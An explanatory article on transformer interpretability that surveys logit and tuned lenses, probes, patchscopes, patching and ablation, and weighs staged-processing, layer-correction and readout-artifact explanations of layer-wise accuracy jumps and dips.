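# Why accuracy jumps and dips across the layers of a transformer language model

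## How accuracy is measured layer by layer, and three ways to read the result

A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It processes the text through a fixed series of layers, about a dozen in small models and several dozen in larger ones, and each layer adjusts a set of internal numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, can stop after any layer and convert the numbers into an answer. Doing this after every layer for a large set of questions gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The curve often rises unevenly. Accuracy can stay flat for many layers and then jump at one of them, and it sometimes falls before the jump.

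Researchers explain the uneven accuracy in three ways. Some attribute it to the model working through stages, and others to later layers correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. A third group attributes it to the conversion step, which may work at some depths and fail at others. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the model runs and what each conversion method assumes.

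### How a transformer runs

Language models process text as tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is one token, and "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". The vocabulary, the list of all tokens, is set before training and doesn't change afterwards. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

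The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). It then keeps one running vector for each token position, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, and each part computes an output from the running vector and adds it back in. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at a pronoun can take in information from an earlier noun. The MLP part works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), with the view of a transformer as components that read from and write to one shared channel.

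Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, treat a layer's two additions as a single vector, the layer's contribution:

c(i) = Attn(x(i)) + MLP(x(i) + Attn(x(i)))

x(i+1) = x(i) + c(i)

Here x(i) is the residual stream as it enters layer i, and x(i+1) is the stream as it leaves. The attention term appears twice in the first line because the MLP works on the stream after attention has added its output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures c(i) by subtracting the state before the layer from the state after it, which doesn't require looking inside the layer.

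Applying the second line over and over gives

x(i+1) = x(0) + c(0) + c(1) + … + c(i)

so the state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. This has a consequence for any talk of correction. A layer cannot delete what an earlier layer wrote. It can only cancel it, by adding a vector that points the other way. Nor does layer 12 receive the contribution of layer 11 as a separate item. It receives the total, and whatever it does about layer 11's work it has to do on the basis of that total.

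After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

### Getting an answer out of an unfinished state

A readout is any method that turns the state after a given layer into an answer. The simplest goes back to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by nostalgebraist. A model's output step turns the last state into token scores, and it can also be applied to earlier states because they are vectors of the same length. So nostalgebraist asked what the output step would produce from the state after layer 12, or layer 33, of a 48-layer GPT-2. The post called this method the logit lens.

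The results mostly made sense. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register), and then better ones, often close to the final output well before the end. Some of these phases were sometimes missing. In the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, after the letters "aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". Later guesses were not always right, though. After "175", the lens gave "million" and later a comma, but the text continued with "billion". One example looks in hindsight like a very late jump. Given a sentence that repeats "when people say plasma" almost word for word, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed it only in the last few layers, even though copying the word looks like an easy task.

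The post also gives an early example of a jump whose size depended on how it was measured. nostalgebraist at first described the input as vanishing in a single discontinuous jump at the first layer, followed by smooth progress. After readers objected, an addendum called this description misleading because it relied on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another but is not a true distance. The same jump was far smaller when measured from the input's side instead of the output's.

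Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show in a formula what the logit lens leaves out. In a model with n layers, the true output, seen from the state x(i), is

W · Norm( x(i) + c(i) + c(i+1) + … + c(n−1) )

and the logit lens sets all the contributions still to come to zero:

LogitLens(x(i)) = W · Norm( x(i) )

The lens therefore assumes that an unfinished state holds its content in the format the output step uses. Nothing guarantees this, as nostalgebraist pointed out. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without changing its computation or losing information, and the lens would produce gibberish. Ordinary transformers are less likely to do this because their layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a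 few big ones. The assumption holds fairly well in GPT-2 but badly in some other models, and the third account of jumps and dips starts from those failures.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues asks for less. For each layer they train a matrix A(i) and a vector b(i) that translate the state into the final format, and then apply the same output step:

TunedLens(x(i)) = W · Norm( A(i)·x(i) + b(i) )

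The vector b(i) estimates what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A(i) corrects for drift in how the model represents information from one layer to the next. Training adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between the lens output and the model's final output, while the model stays frozen. The lens is trained to predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. This method assumes that one linear map and one constant per layer are enough for the prediction. Barez and colleagues add that a lens fitted to the final output can miss intermediate steps on the way to it.

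A probe doesn't use the model's output step. The researcher collects states from one layer, labels each one (with the correct option in a multiple-choice question, say), and trains a small classifier to predict the label. The classifier is usually linear and computes g(V·x + d), where x is the state, V and d are learned, and g turns scores into class probabilities. If it does well on states held back from training, the label is recoverable from that layer. This doesn't establish that the model has the answer there, because the classifier may have learned something that merely correlates with the label, and later layers may never use what it found. To control for the first problem, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy. The second problem calls for an intervention. Unlike either lens, a probe is trained on true labels,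 so it can score well at a layer where the answer can't be read from the model's own vocabulary scores, and its curve need not end at the model's accuracy.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a language model to decode hidden states. They run the model on a prompt and save the state at one layer and one position. Then they start a second run on a neutral prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", whose pattern leads the model to repeat the last item. At a chosen layer of this run, they replace the state at the question mark with the saved one, then run the remaining layers. If the saved state stood for Paris, the continuation should be "Paris". They also used a prompt that elicits a description, inserting the state at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successively later layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great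 Depression, and finally Alexander the Great.

Both lenses are special cases of this scheme that transplant the saved state directly into the final layer, either unchanged or after a linear map. Transplanting to an earlier layer makes the readout more expressive, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the transplant keep computing and may add information that the saved state lacked. The neutral prompt only keeps out further information from the original prompt. So when a patchscope recovers an answer from the middle of the network, the answer may have been complete in the saved state, or the later layers of the second run may have completed it.

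### Changing the computation to test it

Researchers use a readout to measure what can be extracted from a state. To find out what the later layers do with that state, they have to change it and watch the output.

Activation patching replaces a state in one run of the model with a state from another run. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and then on "The Colosseum is in the city of", overwriting the second run's state after layer 11 at the last position with the corresponding state from the first. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state carried enough information for the remaining layers to produce "Paris". Barez and colleagues define the size of the effect as M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M is a score of the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. *How to use and interpret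 activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising, which puts a state from an intact run into a corrupted one to find what restores the behaviour, from noising, which puts a state from a corrupted run into an intact one to find what breaks it. Patchscopes use the same operation but treat the output of the second run as a description of the state.

Ablation removes or blanks a component. Zero ablation sets its output to zeros, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) zero a whole layer in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, which sets c(i) to zero in the notation above, so the layer leaves the residual stream unchanged. Even if ablating a component has little effect, the model may normally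 use it, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Patrawala and colleagues use a graded variant of ablation. They feed layer i+1 the state x(i) + (1+α)·c(i), with α running from −1 to 1. Setting α to −1 removes the contribution of layer i, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles it. They then compare the contribution of layer i+1 across values of α.

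### The accuracy curve, and an invented example

An accuracy curve plots the share of questions with known answers that a readout gets right after each layer. The questions and the readout stay the same throughout. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, and the readout gets 50 right after layer 10, 40 after layer 11 and 70 after layer 12. The fall from 50% to 40% is a dip, a loss that later layers recover. The rise from 40% to 70% is a jump, a large gain within one layer or a few. In the notation above, the readout at layer 11 works on the state x(12), and the jump happens when layer 12 adds c(12) to that state.

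The invented numbers are not far-fetched. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) finds a jump from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, and *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes models that lean towards the wrong answer in mid-network and still end on the right one. Other curves are much smoother. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives the share of next tokens that a twelve-layer model gets right after each layer, over 204,800 tokens, with two readouts of the same states:

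| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Accuracy doesn't dip in either column, and both columns end at the same figure because nothing remains to translate after the last layer. But the last layer adds 4.6 percentage points under the logit lens and only 1.7 under the tuned lens, even though the model's computation is the same in both cases.

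These curves describe progression across layers, as a model works out an answer in a single run. "Progression" can also mean the order in which a model acquires skills during training. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) claims that different models reach fixed accuracy thresholds on a set of tasks in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models), and that tasks made up of simpler ones are mostly learned after their components. A model could learn skills in this order even if its accuracy didn't rise in steps across its layers.

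The two senses of difficulty are empirically linked. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth, the layer by which a network's answer to a given input has effectively settled. It found that in image classifiers, answers settle after a few layers for easy inputs and later for hard ones. Belrose and colleagues applied the idea to Pythia 12B, an open language model with 143 saved training checkpoints. On all eleven tasks in their results, questions whose answers took longer to stabilise in training also tended to settle at a deeper layer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 under the tuned lens. This does not show that the layers retrace the order of training, and an ordering found in training is not evidence about what layer 12 does to the output of layer 11.

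### Three readings of 50, 40, 70

On the staged reading, layer 12 begins a different kind of work from the layers before it. Lad and colleagues, for example, propose that the middle layers build up features of the text without getting much closer to a specific answer, and that a later group of layers turns those features into a prediction. The fall at layer 11 is then incidental. The readout is taken while the model is still building those features, and a small change in them can make the readout right or wrong. If this reading is correct, layer 12 should do the same work whether or not layer 11 was wrong. Its contribution, c(12), should promote the right answer on the 40 questions where the readout was already right as well as on the others, and should stay much the same if a researcher removes the wrong content from x(12).

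The correction reading is that layer 11 caused the dip by writing something wrong into the residual stream, and layer 12 removed it. If so, layer 12's update should depend on the wrong content. Removing that content should make the opposing part of c(12) disappear, and strengthening it should make that part grow. The scaling experiment of Patrawala and colleagues uses this logic, but applies it to everything a layer contributes. The invented curve would need a narrower test, because a layer that merely builds on the previous one also depends on it. For example, if layer 11 brings in the name of a country and layer 12 looks up its capital, deleting layer 11's contribution would disrupt the lookup even though there was no mistake to repair. To count as a correction, layer 12's update must depend on the wrong part in particular and point against it.

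In the third reading, the answer was in the state all along, but layer 11 either moved it into a form that the readout could not pick up or added other information that obscures it. If so, a better readout of the same state should find the answer, and the dip should vanish from the curve. The better readout must not compute the answer itself, so a linear probe with a random-label control, or a tuned lens, is a fairer test than a patchscope with many layers left to run. If the answer turns up, patching can then show whether the later layers use it in that form.

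More than one of these explanations can apply to the same jump. Layer 12 might cancel a wrong candidate on some questions and retrieve a missing fact on others, and part of the 30-point rise might come from the state moving into a format that the lens can decode more accurately.

The accuracy curve cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all three predict 50, 40 and 70 correct answers at layers 10, 11 and 12. The model could be between two steps of its computation at layer 11, it could make errors there and then correct them, or it could have encoded 70 of the answers from layer 10 onwards in a form the lens reads poorly. Accuracy counts the correct answers but doesn't show which questions they were, which wrong answers ranked first on the others, or what layer 12 would have added to a different state. It also hides changes within a layer, because gains and losses offset each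 other. In the *Darkness Visible* data, about 47% of tokens were correct under the tuned lens after at least one layer, but 39% were correct at the end, so at least 8% were correct at some point and then lost. Every point on the curve also depends on both the readout and the state, so the dip itself is provisional until it appears with a second readout.

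## The view that jumps mark stages of processing

On the staged view, a transformer processes a question in a fixed sequence of stages, and accuracy jumps at the depth where one stage ends and the next begins. The answer is missing before the jump because the layers that produce it have not run yet. The earlier layers completed their own stage correctly, so the later layers are not correcting an error.

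Lad and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view, proposing four stages and looking for them in 16 models. They hope to reconcile the idea that every layer moves the prediction a little closer to its final form with the idea that particular components do particular jobs, such as copying a repeated word. Both can be true if processing happens in stages, because layers within a stage can refine each other's output while different stages do different jobs.

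### Deleting and swapping layers

The proposal came from an experiment in which Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and, in separate runs, swapped adjacent ones. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, without retraining, and counted how often the top prediction matched the intact model's.

At most depths, deleting a layer or swapping it with a neighbour left the model's prediction unchanged for 72–95% of tokens. But doing either to the first layer spread every model's predictions thinly over a huge number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can work in either order.

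The researchers also compared states at different depths with centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. The layers fell into blocks, with higher similarity within blocks than between them. This pattern and the uneven damage led the researchers to look for a different kind of work in each region. They extended the study to the Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the measurements used a million tokens of varied text.

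### The four stages

| Stage | Proposed work | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion or swapping; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of the text from its context | Probe accuracy rises, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote tokens appear; the logit lens output starts to narrow |
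| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens appear; MLP outputs grow |

Detokenization is necessary because tokenizers often split words into pieces. At the last piece of "shenanigans", the model has to bring in the earlier pieces before it can treat them as one word. Lad and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention part) that do this in early layers. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. This pattern is absent when the text doesn't end in a multi-token word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested detokenization causally with activation patching. They traced the joining of English word pieces in Llama2-7B to two steps within layer 1, and found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The depth depended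 on how a model encodes the order of its tokens. Joining took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding, which rotates vectors by an angle that depends on position, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. This is good causal evidence for the first stage, but that stage ends long before most accuracy jumps.

During the feature engineering stage, the model's internal state should improve while its prediction stays poor, so evidence for the stage requires measuring both. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. In the same early and middle layers, the logit lens's predictions had high entropy, meaning they spread probability over many tokens. Probes could therefore detect features of meaning well before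 those features had much effect on the predicted token. The probes were not very accurate, though, and even the best scored below 65% on this yes-or-no question.

From about the midpoint, entropy falls steadily and the logit lens output approaches the final one. In all 16 models, prediction neurons also start to appear around this depth and become more common, until suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. A neuron here is a single MLP unit, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix W gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and barely affect the rest, and suppression neurons strongly lower a few. Like the logit lens, this method assumes that W can decode what each layer writes, so it would miss a neuron in an early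 layer that promotes a token in a different format.

For the last stage, the researchers ran each layer twice in a row within blocks of five layers (5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on). Doing this in the second half of a model made its final output more concentrated than normal, and doing it at 80–90% of the depth also improved results on some benchmarks. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version published at NeurIPS 2025, renames this stage residual calibration and calls the whole scheme a hypothesis, while the June 2025 revision calls it a "framework".

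In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied several open models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that the upper layers adjust the model's confidence after it has chosen an answer. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which a small push brought confidence closer to accuracy without reducing the number of right answers. Such a stage changes the probability of the chosen answer but not the choice itself, so it would not show up on an accuracy curve. Some stages may therefore produce neither a jump nor a dip.

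Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may take part in more than one stage. They also note that the signatures are averages over many tokens, and that an individual token may follow a different path. The study doesn't explain why models differ.

### A change halfway through

Csordás, Manning and Potts found a sharper boundary in a much larger model. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* they mostly study Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. They first measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream it enters:

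relative size = ‖c(i)‖ / ‖x(i)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The ratio stays relatively high through the first half of the network, drops around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is largest in the attention parts. Some decline would happen anyway, because the stream grows as layers add to it, and the usual training penalty on large weights discourages later layers from producing proportionally larger outputs. But these effects should make the ratio fall gradually, and in Llama it falls abruptly.

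They then measured the direction of each contribution, using its cosine with the stream:

cosine = c(i) · x(i) / ( ‖c(i)‖ ‖x(i)‖ )

A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value means it cancels some of it, and a value near zero means it writes something unrelated. The value is near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for the next few layers, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. The values turn positive around the middle, at about the depth where the contributions shrink.

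Csordás and colleagues interpret the negative stretch as the model erasing features, with two reservations. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a negative cosine need not mean that a layer removed a particular feature. And when a layer erases one feature and writes another, the measure doesn't capture the new one. The negative values also don't show whether the cancelled content was wrong. They are compatible with Patrawala and colleagues' finding that adjacent layers counteract each other, which is the starting point of the correction view.

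The last measurement concerns what later layers do with the work of earlier ones. The researchers ran a prompt normally, ran it again with layer s skipped, and compared the contributions of every later layer l in the two runs:

effect of s on l = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Here c′(l) is the contribution of layer l when layer s is missing. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. This was true even though the researchers recorded the largest effect over all positions and prompts, which makes an effect easier to find. The late layers still mattered to the output about as much as the early ones, so they do necessary work, but mostly without using each other's results.

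The difference was even clearer when the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. In this model, then, the first half computes things that other positions later use, and the second half mostly helps predict the next token. A jump near the middle could be where the network switches from the first kind of computation to the second.

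Csordás and colleagues take a more skeptical view. They think that the second half only refines a probability distribution, and that large models make poor use of their depth. In a separate experiment, they trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger, independently trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which they take as a sign that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. If so, the extra layers don't add new kinds of work. The result still fits the staged view, since it implies that the order of the work carries over from one model to another.

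### Gathering the options, then choosing one

The stages of general text processing change over many layers, so they can't by themselves explain a rise from 32% to 71% in a single layer, like the one in Llama-3.1-8B. Explaining that rise by stages requires a more specific sequence, tied to the task. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe one in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, first on ordinary Wikipedia text and then on questions with a fixed set of answers.

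On ordinary text, the early layers mostly favour very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first for more than 75% of prefixes after the first layer, but for only about 33% after the final layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions, and nearly all of the first-layer predictions outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues argue that a common token is the best prediction at this stage because the early layers haven't yet brought in much context and the MLPs that hold factual knowledge lie further up.

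The pattern could instead come from the lens, since its training favors getting common tokens right. To check this, the researchers retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent early prediction, so a simple training bias is unlikely. This doesn't quite establish that the model is guessing, because any lens trained to match the final output should fall back on common words when a state holds little information. Under either explanation, the early states contain little about the particular token to come.

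On multiple-choice questions, the valid answers first rise to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the network. These are the letters A to D on MMLU, and "positive" and "negative" on a sentiment task. Their order then keeps changing in the remaining layers, with some bias toward A in the middle layers on MMLU, until one answer stays on top.

If a model first ranks the four answer letters above all other tokens and only later ranks the correct letter first, that alone could produce two jumps in accuracy. A readout that picks the top token from the whole vocabulary scores close to zero before the letters reach the top. Once they fill the top four places, even an arbitrary choice among them scores about 25%, and accuracy rises again when the model starts to rank the correct letter first. A readout that compares only the four letters would start at 25% and show only the second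 jump.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the two phases without relying on the lens, by moving a state from the sentiment task into a run on MMLU. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentiment question and save the state after layer l, at the position where the model is about to answer.
2. Start a run on an MMLU question, and after the same layer overwrite the state at the answer position with the saved one. The other positions keep their MMLU content.
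3. Let the remaining layers run, and record whether the output is an MMLU letter, a sentiment word or something else.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

If the model is still gathering options at layer l, the foreign state should do little harm, because attention in later layers can still read the MMLU question and its examples from the other positions and bring the letters to the answer position. If gathering is over, the answer position already holds "positive" and "negative" as candidates, and the remaining layers will choose between them. The results in Pythia-6.9B matched this prediction. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but it answered an exam question with "positive" or "negative" after a patch beyond the transition.

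Some crossover would happen in almost any model, because later layers can overwrite a state patched in early but can't change one patched in at the very end. The evidence for two phases is that the tuned lens could be used to predict where the crossover would come. The researchers defined the transition as the first layer at which the valid options fill all the top ranks under the lens. This layer matched the crossover in the patching experiment in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but came later than the crossover in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral", which isn't an option in the sentiment task, stayed among the top candidates, and one of the MMLU letters sometimes appeared in lower case. Patching gave similar results in Llama3-8B, so the definition may be too strict. Still, the best evidence for a clean boundary holds only in the three older models and not in Llama3-8B, the newest.

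The experiment also tests only part of the two-phase account. It shows when the answer position becomes committed to one set of options, but not that the model starts working out which option is right only at that point. A model could compute the content of the answer earlier, at other positions, and attach it to a letter later.

### Why accuracy would fall before it rises

Dips in accuracy seem harder to explain than plateaus if each stage builds on the last. The usual explanation is that the model has to replace one kind of content with another, and loses the old content before the new content is ready.

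In the invented example, accuracy goes from 50% to 40% to 70%. Suppose that on one of the questions, the right answer leads its closest rival by 2 points after layer 10. Surface associations between words in the question and the answer add 2.5 points to the lead, and everything else in the state subtracts 0.5. Layer 11 cancels the surface associations, so the right answer trails by 0.5. Layer 12 adds the result of a proper lookup, worth 4 points, so the right answer leads by 3.5. The readout is right, then wrong, then right again, although no layer wrote anything false. Enough questions like this would produce the whole dip.

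The early guesses that Gupta and colleagues describe are one kind of content that a model might have to remove. A guess based on token frequency is sometimes right because the correct token happens to be common. As the model incorporates context, that guess can lose its lead before later layers use the context to support the same token. The negative cosines in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B would also fit a period of removing content followed by one of adding it.

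Deleting layer 11 would test this explanation. If the layer prepares the input for layer 12, the final answers should get worse without it. If it only adds errors, they should get no worse and might improve. Self-repair could hide any decline, though.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found something like the proposed gap between old and new content. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, along with two models trained to produce embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the token at a given position. The probe performed very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle and somewhat better later, then declined again near the end. They also used each layer's states as embeddings for tasks that depend on meaning. Performance on classification,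 retrieval and similarity judgements rose from the early layers, weakened in the middle and recovered near the top. In the embedding models, performance in the middle levelled off or rose slowly more than it fell.

At about 40–60% of the model's depth, the wording of the text is hard to recover and its meaning isn't yet easy to use. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses surface form before it has fully organised the meaning. This is almost exactly what the staged view predicts, and their methods don't use the output vocabulary to look for an answer.

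However, the match with accuracy dips is less close than it appears. Clustering and reranking tasks showed no valley. In a test that asked whether a sentence lies closer to its paraphrase than to a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning, the valley often appeared when the researchers averaged the states over all tokens. Over the same layers, the state at the last token, where researchers usually read out an answer, mostly stagnated or improved slowly. The valley also seems to conflict with the word-sense probes of Lad and colleagues, which did best near the middle. Both results could be true, because recovering the sense of one word is different from recovering the meaning of a whole text, but they show that "meaning" does not appear at a single depth.

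Another set of probing experiments found a dip between two peaks in two large models. The experimenter used short texts and trained probes on several relations, including whether an object is likely to appear in a scene and whether an animal would eat a given food, and on analogies between four items. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, properties of single objects were easiest to recover at layers 2–7, relations between two items at layers 8–12 and four-item analogies at layers 10–15, which is the order the staged view predicts. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, relations and analogies peaked at layers 12–16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25–33. Qwen-2.5-72B showed the same double peak, but DeepSeek-V2.5, a still larger model that sends each token through only some of its MLP units, did not.

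A further experiment may help explain the dip. The experimenter put about 100 words of filler after the items and probed the last word of the filler to test how much information about the items the model carried forward. This information became easier to recover during the dip, and peaked at around the same depth as the second peak for the short texts. The experimenter offers two explanations. The large model may contain two hierarchies, where the first builds up the meaning of a phrase or sentence and the second uses the results to represent the wider context. Or the dip may occur because the model is using global information to update the local representations it formed at the first peak.

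Both explanations hold that the middle layers do useful work while the probe score is down. But the double peak was clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP parts, and the evidence for it was weaker in the residual stream, which adds those outputs together. The layers may write less about a relation while the stream still holds what earlier layers wrote. No one intervened on the states between the peaks, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

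### Does the order of training matter?

A more ambitious version of the staged view holds that if a model learns simple skills first and builds later ones on them, its layers may follow a similar order when it answers a question. The main support comes from Pythia 12B, where Belrose and colleagues found that answers that settled later in training also tended to settle at deeper layers of the finished model.

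This result depends heavily on the readout. On QQP, a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation is 0.585 under the tuned lens and −0.340 under the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on 8 of the 11 tasks. This is evidence that the link is real and that the logit lens partly hides it, though the change of sign on QQP is a reason for some caution.

More basically, both measures track when an answer becomes stable, whether or not it is right. On LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions, the correlation is 0.498 although the finished model gets only 21.4% right. Most of the answers that settled were wrong, so the correlation can't reflect the order in which the model acquired the skill. A simpler explanation is that questions differ in difficulty. An ambiguous question would give the model weak evidence, so its answer would settle late both in training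 and in the layers. This explanation doesn't require particular training phases to correspond to particular layers. To show that they do correspond, researchers would have to find that the layers behind a late jump changed most while the model was learning the later skill.

### Stages or gradual refinement

Critics can use the deletion and swap results to argue against the stages they inspired. If swapping neighbouring layers does little harm, and nobody can say exactly where a stage ends, then perhaps the model improves its state a little at every layer and the "stages" are arbitrary divisions of a smooth process.

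The swap results are weaker evidence against the staged view than this suggests. If the view is right, neighbouring layers within a stage do overlapping work, so most adjacent swaps should be harmless. Only swaps across a boundary should matter, and if a boundary extends over several layers, moving one layer by one place hardly tests it. Agreement of 72–95% also sounds closer to unharmed than it is, since at the lower end removing one layer changes more than a quarter of the top predictions. Most tokens in ordinary text are easier than exam questions, so a layer could be essential for a particular task and still look dispensable on average.

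But robustness to swaps doesn't support stages either, since gradual refinement predicts it too. Better evidence comes from Lad and colleagues, who compared what swapped layers write in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. When a layer runs one place early, its output might resemble what it normally writes, or what the layer it displaced would have written. In the region they assign to feature engineering, the MLPs resembled the displaced layer more, as they would under gradual refinement, with each layer making whatever update the current state requires next. About halfway through the model, this resemblance fell sharply, and the later layers were more specialised, with MLPs that kept writing their own usual output wherever they ran.

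This suggests that refinement and stages each describe part of the network. It also makes the midpoint hard to dismiss as arbitrary, because a smooth process would not explain the change. But the attention heads behaved differently in the two models. In the second half of Pythia, their outputs became dissimilar to those of their neighbours, while in GPT-2 they became more alike. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers to Pythia's 24, has room for more redundancy and smaller steps. If so, the same sequence of work could look like distinct stages in a shallow model and like gradual refinement in a deep one.

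Moving layers further would distinguish the two accounts better than swapping adjacent layers does. If the model refines its state gradually, the damage should grow smoothly with the distance moved. If it works in stages, the damage should stay small inside a stage and rise steeply once the layer crosses a boundary.

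## The view that later layers correct earlier ones

On the correction view, accuracy jumps when a layer repairs a mistake that an earlier layer wrote into the residual stream. In the invented example, the right answer to one question might lead by 2 points after layer 10. Layer 11 adds 3 points to a wrong candidate, so the right answer trails by 1. Layer 12 cancels 2.5 of those points without adding any knowledge about the question, and the right answer leads again by 1.5.

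Training could plausibly lead later layers to correct earlier ones. It penalises only errors in the final output, so a wrong intermediate state doesn't increase the loss if later layers correct it. Early layers also have less context available, because attention needs several layers to combine information from distant positions. A model may do better if its early layers write several likely candidates and later ones remove those that don't fit.

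Some of the evidence comes from ordinary runs, in which the outputs of neighbouring layers oppose each other. Older evidence comes from experiments in which researchers damage a model and later layers compensate.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Patrawala and colleagues ran about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through models from seven open families. At each token they computed the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers. If layers only added new material or reinforced what was there, these cosines would be near zero or positive, as they mostly were for layers further apart. But for adjacent layers the average was about −0.2, and some pairs went as low as −0.4. Adjacent layers opposed each other most strongly in the first two-thirds of the network.

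A cosine measures direction only. The share of layer i's work that the next layer undoes also depends on how much each of them writes:

share undone = −cosine × ‖c(i+1)‖ / ‖c(i)‖

For contributions of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that layer i+1 undoes 20% of what layer i wrote, and a cosine of −0.4 means that it undoes 40%. But at −0.2, the component of layer i+1's contribution perpendicular to layer i's is still 98% as long as the whole contribution, so even a layer that clearly opposes the previous one mostly does something other than cancel it.

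A cosine of −0.1 is already unusual in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues checked this against two null models, which give the cosines to expect if adjacent layers wrote independently. The first draws both vectors at random from a normal distribution, so the expected cosine is 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below that. This comparison overstates how unusual −0.1 is, because real contributions don't spread evenly over all directions. In the layers where opposition is common, 500–800 directions account for 80% of the variance.

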